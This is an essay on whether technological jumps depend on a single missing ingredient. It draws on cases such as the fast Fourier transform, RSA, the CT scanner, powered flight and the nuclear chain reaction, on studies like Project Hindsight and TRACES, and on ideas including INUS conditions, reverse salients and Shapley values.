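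Neither Cooley nor Tukey got the method from Gauss. When Cooley asked whether the idea was new, Tukey referred him to three contemporary statisticians. Cooley later traced the method back to the early twentieth century, and some years after that Herman Goldstine, of the ENIAC project, told him about Gauss. Lloyd Welch at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory independently worked out a version at almost the same time, and Roger Hockney was using another before he had seen any of the papers. Without Gauss's manuscript, the fast Fourier transform would very probably have appeared in the same year.

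### Euler's theorem and RSA encryption

In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders that extended a result of Pierre de Fermat's from 1640. For a whole number n greater than 1, φ(n) is how many of the numbers from 1 to n share no factor with n apart from 1. Euler proved that if a whole number a shares no factor with n apart from 1, then a raised to the power φ(n) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. When n is the product of two different primes p and q, φ(n) is (p − 1)(q − 1).

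Euler's theorem was pure mathematics for two centuries. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English number theorist G. H. Hardy described the work of Fermat, Euler and others like them as almost wholly useless, and was rather glad of it. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a military purpose for number theory "for many years". In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT used Euler's theorem to build the RSA cipher, named after their initials.

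In a toy example, the person who wants to receive secret messages chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33. Then φ(n) is 2 × 10 = 20. She picks two numbers whose product is one more than a multiple of 20, here e = 3 and d = 7. She publishes n and e and keeps d secret. To send the number 4, a sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power and takes the remainder again. Because 31 is 2 less than 33, she can compute (−2)⁷ = −128 instead. This is 4 more than −132, a multiple of 33, so the remainder is 4, the original message.

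The two steps together raise 4 to the power 21, and 4²¹ = 4²⁰ × 4. Euler's theorem guarantees that 4²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so 4²¹ leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31. She needs 20 to find 7, and she needs the factors of 33 to find 20. Factoring 33 is easy, but the inventors recommended an n of about 200 digits, and nobody knew a practical way to factor numbers that long.

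Several other things were needed before the theorem was useful. One was the idea of a cipher with a public encryption key, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976 without a complete example. Another was a fast test for whether a large number is prime, which Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen had just devised. Users also needed computers that could raise hundred-digit numbers to large powers, and networks on which strangers had to exchange secrets. Even then, most people had no use for RSA until web browsers adopted it in the 1990s. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same cipher in 1973, but the agency did not use it at the time and kept it secret until 1997.

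Unlike Cooley, these inventors knew the old theory well. Euler's theorem was in every textbook on number theory, and Cocks had studied the subject as a graduate student. RSA therefore best fits the popular story, in which somebody turns an unused piece of pure mathematics into a new technology. RSA would not exist without Euler's theorem, but public-key encryption still could. In 1978 Robert McEliece published a public-key cipher that relies on error-correcting codes instead, though few people used it because its keys are much longer than RSA's.

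Hardy was wrong about the long run, but he had said "for many years", and 33 years passed before Cocks found his cipher. So his remark doesn't prove that experts can't foresee the uses of their own field, though it is sometimes cited as proof.

### Radon's transform and the CT scanner

When a thin X-ray beam passes through a body, each tissue in its path absorbs part of the beam. The logarithm of the ratio between the beam's strength going in and its strength coming out equals the total absorption along the path, but does not show where on the path the absorption happened. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that the totals along every line through a flat slice are enough to recover the value at every point in it, and gave a formula for doing so.

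A slice of four squares shows why the number of angles matters. Suppose the absorptions are 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Beams along the rows give totals of 3 and 7, and beams down the columns give 4 and 6. A slice with 0 and 3 in the top row and 4 and 3 in the bottom row would give the same totals. A diagonal beam through the top-left and bottom-right squares gives 5 for the true slice and 3 for the other, and with this extra total only one solution remains. Medical scans involve the same problem with thousands of squares.

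Radon had no medical purpose. The physicist Allan Cormack came to the problem in 1956, when a Cape Town hospital needed someone to supervise its radioactive isotopes and he was the only nuclear physicist in the city. He noticed that the doctors planned radiation treatment as though the body were uniform. In *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It* (1979), Cormack recalls assuming that somebody had solved the problem in the sixty years since the discovery of X-rays. He found no solution in the literature and worked one out himself, on and off, over several years. In 1963 he tested his method on a disc of aluminium and plastic that stood in for a head with two tumours, and the calculated values agreed well with the true ones.

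Cormack's papers of 1963 and 1964 attracted almost no attention. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, only three people asked for a reprint of the 1963 paper. Cormack found a request from a Swiss centre for avalanche research the most interesting. He notes that the method would have worked on snow if someone could have put the detector or the source under it.

In 1971, 54 years after Radon's paper, doctors in London made the first scan of a patient's brain with a machine that Godfrey Hounsfield had built at the British company EMI. Radon's formula could not have helped a hospital in 1917, because a useful picture takes tens of thousands of measurements and far too much arithmetic to do by hand. Hounsfield needed detectors whose readings he could turn into numbers, a computer to process them, and a company willing to pay for the work. His first laboratory version took nine days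 to scan an object and two and a half hours of computer time to produce the picture.

*Perspectives*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website, recounts that Hounsfield knew of neither Radon's work nor Cormack's. He treated the picture as a very large version of the four-square puzzle and had the computer solve it by successive corrections. Cormack learned of Radon's paper only in the early 1970s. By then he had also discovered that Harald Cramér and Herman Wold had solved the problem in statistics in 1936, and that others had worked on it in radio astronomy, electron microscopy and optics. Cormack and Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979 for work that did not draw on Radon's.

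In two of the three cases, the people who built the technology had to rediscover the mathematics, and several of them did so at about the same time. This suggests that the ideas were not especially hard to find once someone had the problem and the equipment. If so, the length of the delay mainly reflects how long the equipment took to arrive. Gauss's manuscript did not set off a sudden advance, which is a reason to doubt that a similar manuscript sitting in an archive today would. In the third case, RSA, the mathematics did not have to be rediscovered, but the theorem could not be used this way until there were computers, networks and the idea of a public key.

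### What the famous cases leave out

These three cases are well known because the mathematics turned out to be useful, so, like Boole's, they can't show how often theoretical advances become useful. To find out, someone would have to fill in a table like this one.

| | A new capability followed | No new capability followed |
|---|---|---|
| **A new theory came first** | Fast Fourier transform, RSA, CT scanner | Catastrophe theory |
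| **No new theory came first** | Steam engine | Perpetual-motion machines |

The top row gives the chance that a theory leads to a capability, and the left-hand column gives the share of capabilities that began with a theory. People often confuse the two. Most important technologies could depend on earlier pure mathematics even if hardly any pure mathematics leads to a technology. Comparing the two rows would show whether inventors do better with a theory than without one, but that requires all four cells, including the bottom-right one. All the cases described so far come from the top-left cell.

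The steam engine is the standard example of a capability that came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. James Watt made it far more efficient in the 1760s by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of how much work any heat engine can get from a given amount of heat until 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics date from around 1850. Between the 1810s and the 1840s, engineers at the mines of Cornwall roughly tripled the work their engines got from a bushel of coal, mostly by trying things and publishing the results in a monthly report.

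The steam engine came before the theory of heat engines, but arguably not before the science it relied on. Newcomen's engine worked because the atmosphere pushed a piston into a partial vacuum, and scientists had discovered the weight of the atmosphere in the 1640s. He may have heard of their experiments, though there is no good evidence that he did. Theory also influenced later engines. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine as close as he could get to Carnot's ideal.

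Catastrophe theory illustrates the top-right cell. In 1972 René Thom, one of the most admired mathematicians in France, published a book on how smooth changes in conditions can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. He had shown that when no more than four factors control a system of a certain kind, the abrupt changes take only seven basic forms. Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied the theory to stock-market crashes, prison riots and aggression in dogs, and in 1976 *Newsweek* compared its importance to that of calculus. The next year Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* that many of the applications rested on vague definitions and bad assumptions. Physicists still use the mathematics to describe the bright lines that form where light focuses, but it is hard to name a technology that depends on it.

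However, nobody can be sure that a theory belongs in the top-right cell. In 1940 Hardy would have put Euler's theorem there. Any count of theories that led nowhere includes some whose use hasn't come yet, so it makes theory look less fruitful than it is, especially for recent work. Even someone who has seen an obscure theorem become useful may not recognise the next one. Cormack ended his Nobel lecture with new results of his own, which extended Radon's problem from straight lines to circles. He said he didn't know what use they had. He thought some of them might help with ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, but called this "by no means certain".

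### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American government agencies looked for better evidence than anecdotes and reached almost opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense wanted to know what it was getting for the roughly $10 billion it had spent on science and technology since the Second World War. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the final report of its investigation.

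Teams of scientists and engineers studied twenty recent military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, two naval mines, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Where possible, they compared each system with an older one that did the same job and looked for knowledge that only the newer one used. They traced this knowledge back to "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and considered only work done since the Second World War. They documented 710 events and estimated that a fuller search would have found two to three times as many.

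The investigators classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. A known military need had motivated nearly 95% of them. Only about two of the 710 events (0.3%) came from undirected science, meaning research not commissioned for a practical purpose, so the study offers little evidence of cases like Boole's in the history of missiles.

The investigators also concluded that a new system improved on the old one because of a hundred or more advances working together, each fairly insignificant alone. The necessary advances had often not been made when people thought they had. Before work began on the Lance missile, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, officials were assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reports that this was wrong in all three cases. About 41% of Lance's events happened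 after its development had started. Engineers had extrapolated from experience, and discovered what was missing when they tried to build the system.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research in American universities, had an interest in a different answer and commissioned a reply from a research institute in Chicago. The reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES, follows five innovations back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials then used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way to study unstable molecules by freezing them in a solid). Some of these histories go back to the 1850s.

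The researchers classified about 70% of the events as "non-mission" research, which scientists did to gain knowledge without regard to its use. They classified around 20% as "mission-oriented" research, which aimed at a particular application, and 10% as development. The non-mission events were most frequent between twenty and thirty years before the innovation.

The usual explanation for the disagreement is that Hindsight's investigators did not look back far enough. Their own data partly support this. They found that results from undirected research sometimes took twenty years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine for basic research on an assigned problem, so a search that goes back only twenty years will miss many of the slower results. The project's leaders knew this and acknowledged in 1967 that one could compare a military radio of 1966 with one of 1916, but they thought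 so much had changed in between that the history would be very hard to reconstruct.

We can estimate how much the cut-off matters from the figures in TRACES. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already taken place. If we start with a hundred events in the proportions above and discard those that happened more than twenty years before the innovation, about 21 non-mission and 12 mission-oriented events are left, along with at most 10 development events. Non-mission research still makes up nearly half of what remains, and with a ten-year cut-off it would make up over a third. The shorter period can therefore account for a fall from 70% to perhaps 40% or 50%, but not to 0.3%.

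Most of the gap must come from other differences between the studies. Hindsight counted only what separated a new system from its predecessor, so it left out knowledge that both relied on. Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, for example, are essential to a guided missile, but they were also essential to the previous one. TRACES dealt with things that had no direct predecessor. It also chose innovations that were already close to scientific research, such as the electron microscope, which is a scientific instrument, and matrix isolation, which is of interest mainly to chemists. The definitions also differed. An event in Hindsight had to include some practical test of an idea, which tends to exclude pure theory, while each TRACES team decided for itself what counted as research without a mission.

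The finding about military need is also weaker than it looks. The economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg objected in 1979 that studies of this kind use "need" so loosely that almost any successful invention can be said to meet one. The Defense Department's own report cautions that the project did not examine the role of basic science. It adds that people who didn't know wave mechanics probably could not have invented the transistor, however much they wanted a smaller amplifier.

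The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Engineers improve existing machines in many small steps, drawing mostly on recent, directed work. New kinds of devices more often have roots in research that nobody meant to apply. The work of Boole and Radon fits this second pattern, so TRACES is the closer match. But TRACES covered five innovations chosen by an interested party, so it can't show how common such origins are.

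Both studies also began with successes and worked backwards, so they cover the left-hand column of the table and can't be used to estimate what fraction of undirected research leads to anything. The same is true of later work in this tradition. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, compare the original Hindsight findings with studies of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and a portable missile, all of which the Army put into service.

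### Larger samples

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, tried to make the backward method more systematic. For a paper in *Science* in 1976, they asked specialists to vote on the ten most important clinical advances in treating heart and lung disease over the previous thirty years. The list included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Comroe and Dripps then went through thousands of articles and, with the help of consultants, selected 529 as essential to one or more of the advances. Of these, 41% reported work done with no clinical purpose.

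This is a much better sample than five innovations, and its result falls between those of Hindsight and TRACES. But the result depends on which articles experts considered essential, and Comroe and Dripps openly wanted to defend the funding of basic research. In 2003, Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the exercise for the intensive care of newborn babies. They judged the original method neither reliable nor repeatable. Using citations instead of expert choice, they put the share of basic research somewhere between 2% and 21%. These figures show how sensitive the answer is to the choice of articles, but they do not directly refute the original result, because Grant's team defined basic research slightly differently and studied a different field from heart surgery.

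Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations instead of expert choice. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, they linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles and measured the shortest citation chain between them. An article cited by a patent is at distance 1, an article cited by that article is at distance 2, and so on. They found that 61% of patents connect back to some research article. Of the articles with at least one citation, 80% connect forward to some patent, usually at a distance of two to four. Mathematics was the most remote field, with a typical distance of about five.

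The 80% is the most relevant number in any of these studies because it comes from starting with the research and tracing what came of it. It covers the top row of the table, including the failures. But it greatly overstates how often theory leads to an invention. It leaves out articles that nobody ever cited. A citation also doesn't prove dependence, since authors cite work for background or out of courtesy, and patent lawyers and examiners add references that the inventor may never have read. A chain of four or five citations can connect almost any article to almost any patent. And a patent need not represent a new capability, even a small one.

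For the cases that interest us here, the method errs in the opposite direction, by missing links. The articles in the data go back only to 1945, so Gauss, Euler, Boole and Radon are missing. Even with older records, the links would often be absent, because people stop citing a result once it is in the textbooks, and they can't cite a paper they have never heard of. For that last reason, Ahmadpoor and Jones could not have traced Hounsfield's work back to Radon's.

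Late recognition has been easier to measure. In a 2015 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Qing Ke and colleagues studied more than 22 million scientific papers to find out how many were "sleeping beauties", papers that few people cite for years and many cite later. Earlier researchers had counted these by setting thresholds, such as fewer than two citations a year for ten years, and found that they were very rare. Ke and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a score. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divided the paper's shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then added up the results.

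A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. If a paper gets no citations for ten years and then ten in a single year, its line climbs by one citation a year, so the gaps are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and the score is 45. If the same burst comes after fifty years, the score is 245.

The scores vary continuously, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. So there is no natural cutoff for calculating what percentage of papers are recognised late, but long delays are less unusual than the earlier counts suggested. One of the highest scores belongs to a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points. It introduced what is now called principal component analysis, a way to summarise data with many variables, and its citations rose sharply around 2002. Another belongs to a 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on making graphite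 oxide. Chemists began to cite it in large numbers after physicists in 2004 isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, because graphite oxide is a convenient starting material for making graphene.

Citations are a poor proxy for capabilities, partly because scientists can use an idea without citing the paper it came from. Pearson's method was in routine use under other people's names for decades before 2002. The Hummers recipe is more like the Fourier transform and the CT scanner, because it had been available for 46 years before somebody else's discovery made it important.

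## Whether a jump can have a single missing ingredient

The 1958 recipe for graphite oxide became important only after physicists isolated graphene, so graphene could be called the missing ingredient. But a chemist who already had a flake of graphene and wanted a kilogram would have called the recipe the missing ingredient. Anyone who credits a jump to one ingredient needs a reason to choose it over the others.

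We can test the single-ingredient claim on a particular jump by checking whether capability rose soon after somebody added the new element, and whether the other ingredients were good enough for the technology, not just available.

There are two objections to the claim that a jump can have a single missing ingredient. The economist Robin Hanson objects on empirical grounds in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*. He reads the literature on innovation as showing that most value comes from many small innovations, and that the rarer ones with wide scope usually need many small supporting ones. He is describing what usually happens, so exceptions are possible. The other objection is that the claim makes no sense, because when a technology needs five things, nobody can say which of them produced it.

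### Causes and what people take as given

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house down. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, and the other conditions would not have started a fire without the short circuit.

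Mackie calls this an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In symbols, the fire happens if and only if (AX or Y), where A is the short circuit, X is the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and Y is every other way the house could catch fire. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) gives Mackie's later wording, which replaces "necessary" with "non-redundant". The change helps with technology, where one part can often replace another. For example, a computer needs switches, but they can be relays or vacuum tubes.

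Shannon's algebra and the relays were both INUS conditions of simplifying relay circuits by rule, so the definition doesn't single out one ingredient. Mackie needs a second idea to explain why people usually name only one. This is the *causal field*, the background people take for granted when they ask a question. For example, exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer this year and not earlier, but not why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not.

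Similarly, if we ask why telephone engineers could simplify circuits by rule in 1938 but not in 1928, the answer is the algebra, and the relays are part of the background. The algebra becomes part of the background if we ask instead why Boole's readers couldn't do this in 1854, and the answer is then telephone exchanges full of relays. Mackie admits that it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the field.

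The claim that a jump had a single missing ingredient makes sense only relative to a background of ingredients already in place. A historian can make almost any ingredient the decisive one by choosing the right background for comparison, but a forecaster has to start from whatever exists on the day of the forecast and ask how many ingredients are still missing.

Philosophers still dispute whether causation can be defined in terms of INUS conditions. *Reductive INUS theory* gives an example in which even a very strict version of the theory isn't enough to identify, from patterns of events, the causal structure that produced them. Historians of technology face a harder problem because they can observe only one run of events.

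### Reverse salients

Engineers face a more practical version of the problem when they try to find the part that is holding a system back. The historian Thomas Hughes called this part a *reverse salient* in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 book on electrification. According to Rough Type's *Reverse salients*, he took the term from military jargon, where it means a section of an advancing force that has fallen behind the front. Progress stops until somebody fixes the lagging part, then resumes until another part lags.

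Edison's first power stations could supply customers only within about a mile, because they sent direct current at low voltage and lost too much power as heat in the wires. The loss is proportional to the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, so it cuts the loss a hundredfold. Transformers made this easy with alternating current. Electrification also needed a good alternating-current motor for factories, though for a while the transformer had seemed to be the only missing ingredient. Nikola Tesla and others developed such a motor in the late 1880s.

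A reverse salient can be an institution rather than a machine. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025), an interview with Hughes, describes how apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England delayed electrification for many years.

In this account, one component can be the obstacle at each moment, even though a dozen were obstacles at some point. The single-ingredient claim can therefore be true of every step without being true of the whole history. The steps are also less mysterious than the claim's supporters tend to suggest, because engineers who run into the same obstacle every day usually know what it is. However, Hughes was describing systems that already existed, and when Boole published his algebra in 1847, there were no computer engineers to notice that they needed it.

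### The arithmetic of complements

A simple model shows why the last ingredient can seem so powerful. Suppose capability is the product of five factors, each measuring the quality of one ingredient from 0 to 1. The economist Michael Kremer used a similar formula in his O-ring theory of production (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the table, the fifth factor improves from 0.1 to 0.9.

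| Other four factors | Capability before | Capability after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | 0.066 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 each | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00008 |

Capability rises ninefold in both rows, but the absolute gain is about 6,500 times larger in the first. An invention that looked revolutionary in the first world would look minor in the second. Hanson thinks something like this happened with science. He guesses that people had tried similar ways of working many times before, but with too few participants to achieve much.

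Suppose that all five factors start at 0.1 and engineers raise one of them to 0.9 each year. Capability goes from 0.00001 to 0.00009, 0.0008, 0.007, 0.066 and 0.59. About 89% of the total rise comes in the fifth year, so on an ordinary chart the technology seems to appear suddenly. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same numbers form a straight line, and the fifth year is unsurprising because capability rises ninefold, as it did every year before.

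Which chart is better depends on what people want from the technology. The Roots of Progress argues that a difference in degree can become a difference in kind when an invention becomes practical, and that this is why Edison's laboratory deserves credit for the light bulb. Earlier bulbs burned out quickly or used expensive platinum. A bulb that is 7% of the way to being practical is useless to someone who wants to light a house.

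The last ingredient gets the credit only because the other four are already in place. If they had arrived in a different order, another one would have had the same effect. Removing any one of the five would reduce capability from 0.59 to 0.066, a loss of 89%. Each is therefore "responsible" for 89% of the capability, and the shares add up to 444%. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes a related remark by Yudkowsky that removing gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. He is right, but the same would be true of many other gears in the machine.

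The *Shapley value* divides the credit so that the shares add up to 100%. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group of players win together. Each ingredient's share is the amount it adds when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. In the example above, the ingredients are interchangeable, so each gets a fifth.

Factors get different shares of the credit when they improve by different amounts. Suppose there are only two factors, A and B. A goes from 0.5 to 1 and B from 0.1 to 1, so capability rises from 0.05 to 1. If A improves first, it adds 0.05 and B adds 0.9. If B improves first, it adds 0.45 and A adds 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, A adds 0.275 and B adds 0.675, so A gets 29% of the credit and B gets 71%. If we had used only the order in which they actually improved, A's share would have been either 5% or 53%.

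This is fairer than giving everything to the last arrival, but it also has problems. Some orders of arrival are impossible, since nobody could have written a web browser before there were computers. The answer also depends on how we list the ingredients. If a historian counts four of the five equal factors in the example as one ingredient called "everything else", the remaining factor's share rises from 20% to 44%, although nothing about the technology has changed.

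Multiplying the factors is also an assumption. If capability were the average of the five factors, raising one from 0.1 to 0.9 would add 0.16 regardless of the others, so no single ingredient could be the missing one. Real technologies are somewhere between these two models. An aeroplane with no engine can't take off by itself, but a weak engine can be enough if the propellers are good.

### Powered flight

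In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told an audience of engineers in Chicago that people already knew how to build wings and engines well enough. He said the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved the problem of balancing and steering. Wright was one of the best-informed people in the field, and he had some evidence that control was the single missing ingredient. In 1894 Hiram Maxim had built an enormous steam-powered machine that briefly lifted off its track, but he had no good way to control it. Otto Lilienthal, who steered his gliders by shifting his weight, had died in a crash in 1896.

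The Wright brothers had a promising answer to the control problem, which was to twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. But the lift of their 1901 glider had been only about a third of what they had calculated. Engineers computed lift as

L = k × V² × S × C

where V is the speed of the air, S is the area of the wing, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant. The accepted value of k was 0.005, a figure that had been in use since the eighteenth century. The brothers worked out that it was closer to 0.0033, which explained part of the shortfall. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested up to two hundred small wings to find better values of C. The glider they built from these results in 1902 flew well, and a movable rudder completed the control system.

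They then found that there was no usable theory of propellers, so they developed one by treating a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral. They estimated early on that the aeroplane needed about 90 pounds of thrust at 23 miles an hour, which is 5.5 horsepower. They aimed for a propeller that turned 66% of the engine's power into thrust, which would need an engine of about 8 horsepower. A propeller that turned only 40% into thrust would need nearly 14. Their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built a 12-horsepower engine in about six weeks.

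Wilbur had therefore underestimated what was missing. When he gave the lecture, he still needed corrected lift data and good enough control, propellers and a light engine. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903. Nine days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had crashed into the Potomac River for the second time. Its 52-horsepower engine produced far more power for its weight than Taylor's, so a good engine wasn't enough.

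Most accounts of the Wrights' success don't quite fit the rule that the last ingredient gets the credit. The engine and propellers came last, but these accounts credit the Wrights mainly for control, probably because other people could build light engines while nobody else had a comparable control system. So credit can also go to the ingredient that was hardest to find elsewhere.

### The nuclear chain reaction

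Nuclear energy is a much better case for a single missing ingredient. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, said that anyone who hoped for power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of a way to get that power. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those could split two atoms, then four, then eight. After about eighty doublings there would be enough neutrons to split every atom in a pound of uranium.

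Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 but didn't know which element would sustain one. He investigated beryllium and indium, but neither works. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons had produced barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had shown that the split also releases neutrons.

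Nearly everything needed to discover fission was available years before the discovery. Chemists had known of uranium since 1789, and physicists had been able to produce neutrons since 1932. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anybody followed this up. For over four years, the missing ingredient was the recognition that Fermi's group had split uranium.

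The chain reaction also has a real threshold, at k = 1, where k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is 0.87, a single neutron leads to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about eight, neutrons in all before the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, the number grows until something stops it. Fermi measured 0.87 in a stack of graphite and uranium in New York in 1941. k is a product of factors, much as in the model above, and one factor depends on how many neutrons the materials absorb without fission. The graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, so Szilard pressed manufacturers for purer graphite. German physicists tested graphite that was probably contaminated, decided that graphite was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's team in Chicago got k above 1 on 2 December 1942.

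So even the chain reaction needed purer materials as well as the discovery of fission, and a bomb needed far more. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that readily sustains an explosive chain reaction, and separating it took a new kind of factory. The alternative was plutonium, which had to be made in large reactors. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. More than four-fifths of the money went to the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs.

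The project also ran into new reverse salients. The first large reactor shut down within hours of starting because one of its waste products, xenon, absorbed neutrons. Its builders could fix this only because cautious engineers had left room for extra fuel. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that their simplest bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium from the reactors, and they had to develop a much harder one.

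The discovery of fission was nearly the single missing ingredient for the chain reaction, but not for the bomb, whose explosive power was the large jump (measured in the next section). Fission was also discovered through experiment rather than theory. The theoretical advance was Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, which led to no new capability for five years, and other physicists had the same idea independently almost as soon as they heard about fission.

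### Simultaneous discovery

The repeated discovery of the fast Fourier transform suggests that lack of the idea was not what had delayed progress, and there are many similar cases. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. One of their examples, quoted in Kelly (2010), *Convergence*, is the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. "Given the railroad and electric motors," they ask, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

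In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have only one discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He pointed out that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries stayed unknown until after his death and other people made them anyway. Shannon, Nakashima and Shestakov fit the same pattern.

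However, a list of multiples shows only that they are possible. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for studies that also count the cases without a rival. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is around 2.5%. A study of protein structures submitted to a central database found that more than one team had been working on 2.9% of them. For American patents, Clancy compares 1,329 official disputes over who invented something first with 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of 0.02%.

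He then supposes that one scientist drops an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. This suggests that most ideas are far from inevitable. But most ideas are also minor, and Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. The rate probably isn't constant. Einstein's rivals had a strong reason to work on his problems, while few people race to solve the structure of an obscure protein.

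The Cold War provides another test, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. So a country of capable people can miss something that others with similar training have found.

Merton recognised part of this difficulty in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he says that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions. We know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried and failed. If fewer people had tried, perhaps nobody would have succeeded.

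Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, try to settle the question with citations. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had each displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new one without the old. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries, and concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples. One of their examples is Turing and Alonzo Church, who both built on Gödel's results on the limits of proof. That case is convincing, but two papers can replace the same older work without making the same discovery. The measure can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that if one co-discoverer cites the other, later papers that cite both count as followers of older work, so the measure can fail to detect the breakthrough.

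Even a perfect count would be evidence more about people than about ideas. Mackie discusses a crime committed by Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent other men if they had refused. We still say that Smith and Jones caused the crime. Similarly, Elisha Gray reached the patent office only a few hours after Alexander Graham Bell, as the writer Brian Potter recounts on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). The world could have had the telephone without Bell, but it still needed somebody's design for one.

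For the same reason, multiple discovery doesn't refute the single-ingredient claim. Ogburn and Thomas practically assume the claim in their remark about the electric railway, since railways and motors already existed and only one step remained. Multiple discoveries suggest that such a step seldom stays missing for long in a field where many people are looking. They can also show which complement came last. The historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*. Several inventors then produced much better bulbs around 1880, and an important reason was a pump that could remove nearly all the air from the glass. Hermann Sprengel, who is little known outside the history of technology, had invented it in 1865.

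### Old parts in new combinations

The economist W. Brian Arthur argues in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that every new technology combines existing ones, whose parts are themselves technologies, and that each ultimately uses some natural phenomenon. His account offers an explanation for multiples, because people with access to the same parts will often think of the same combinations.

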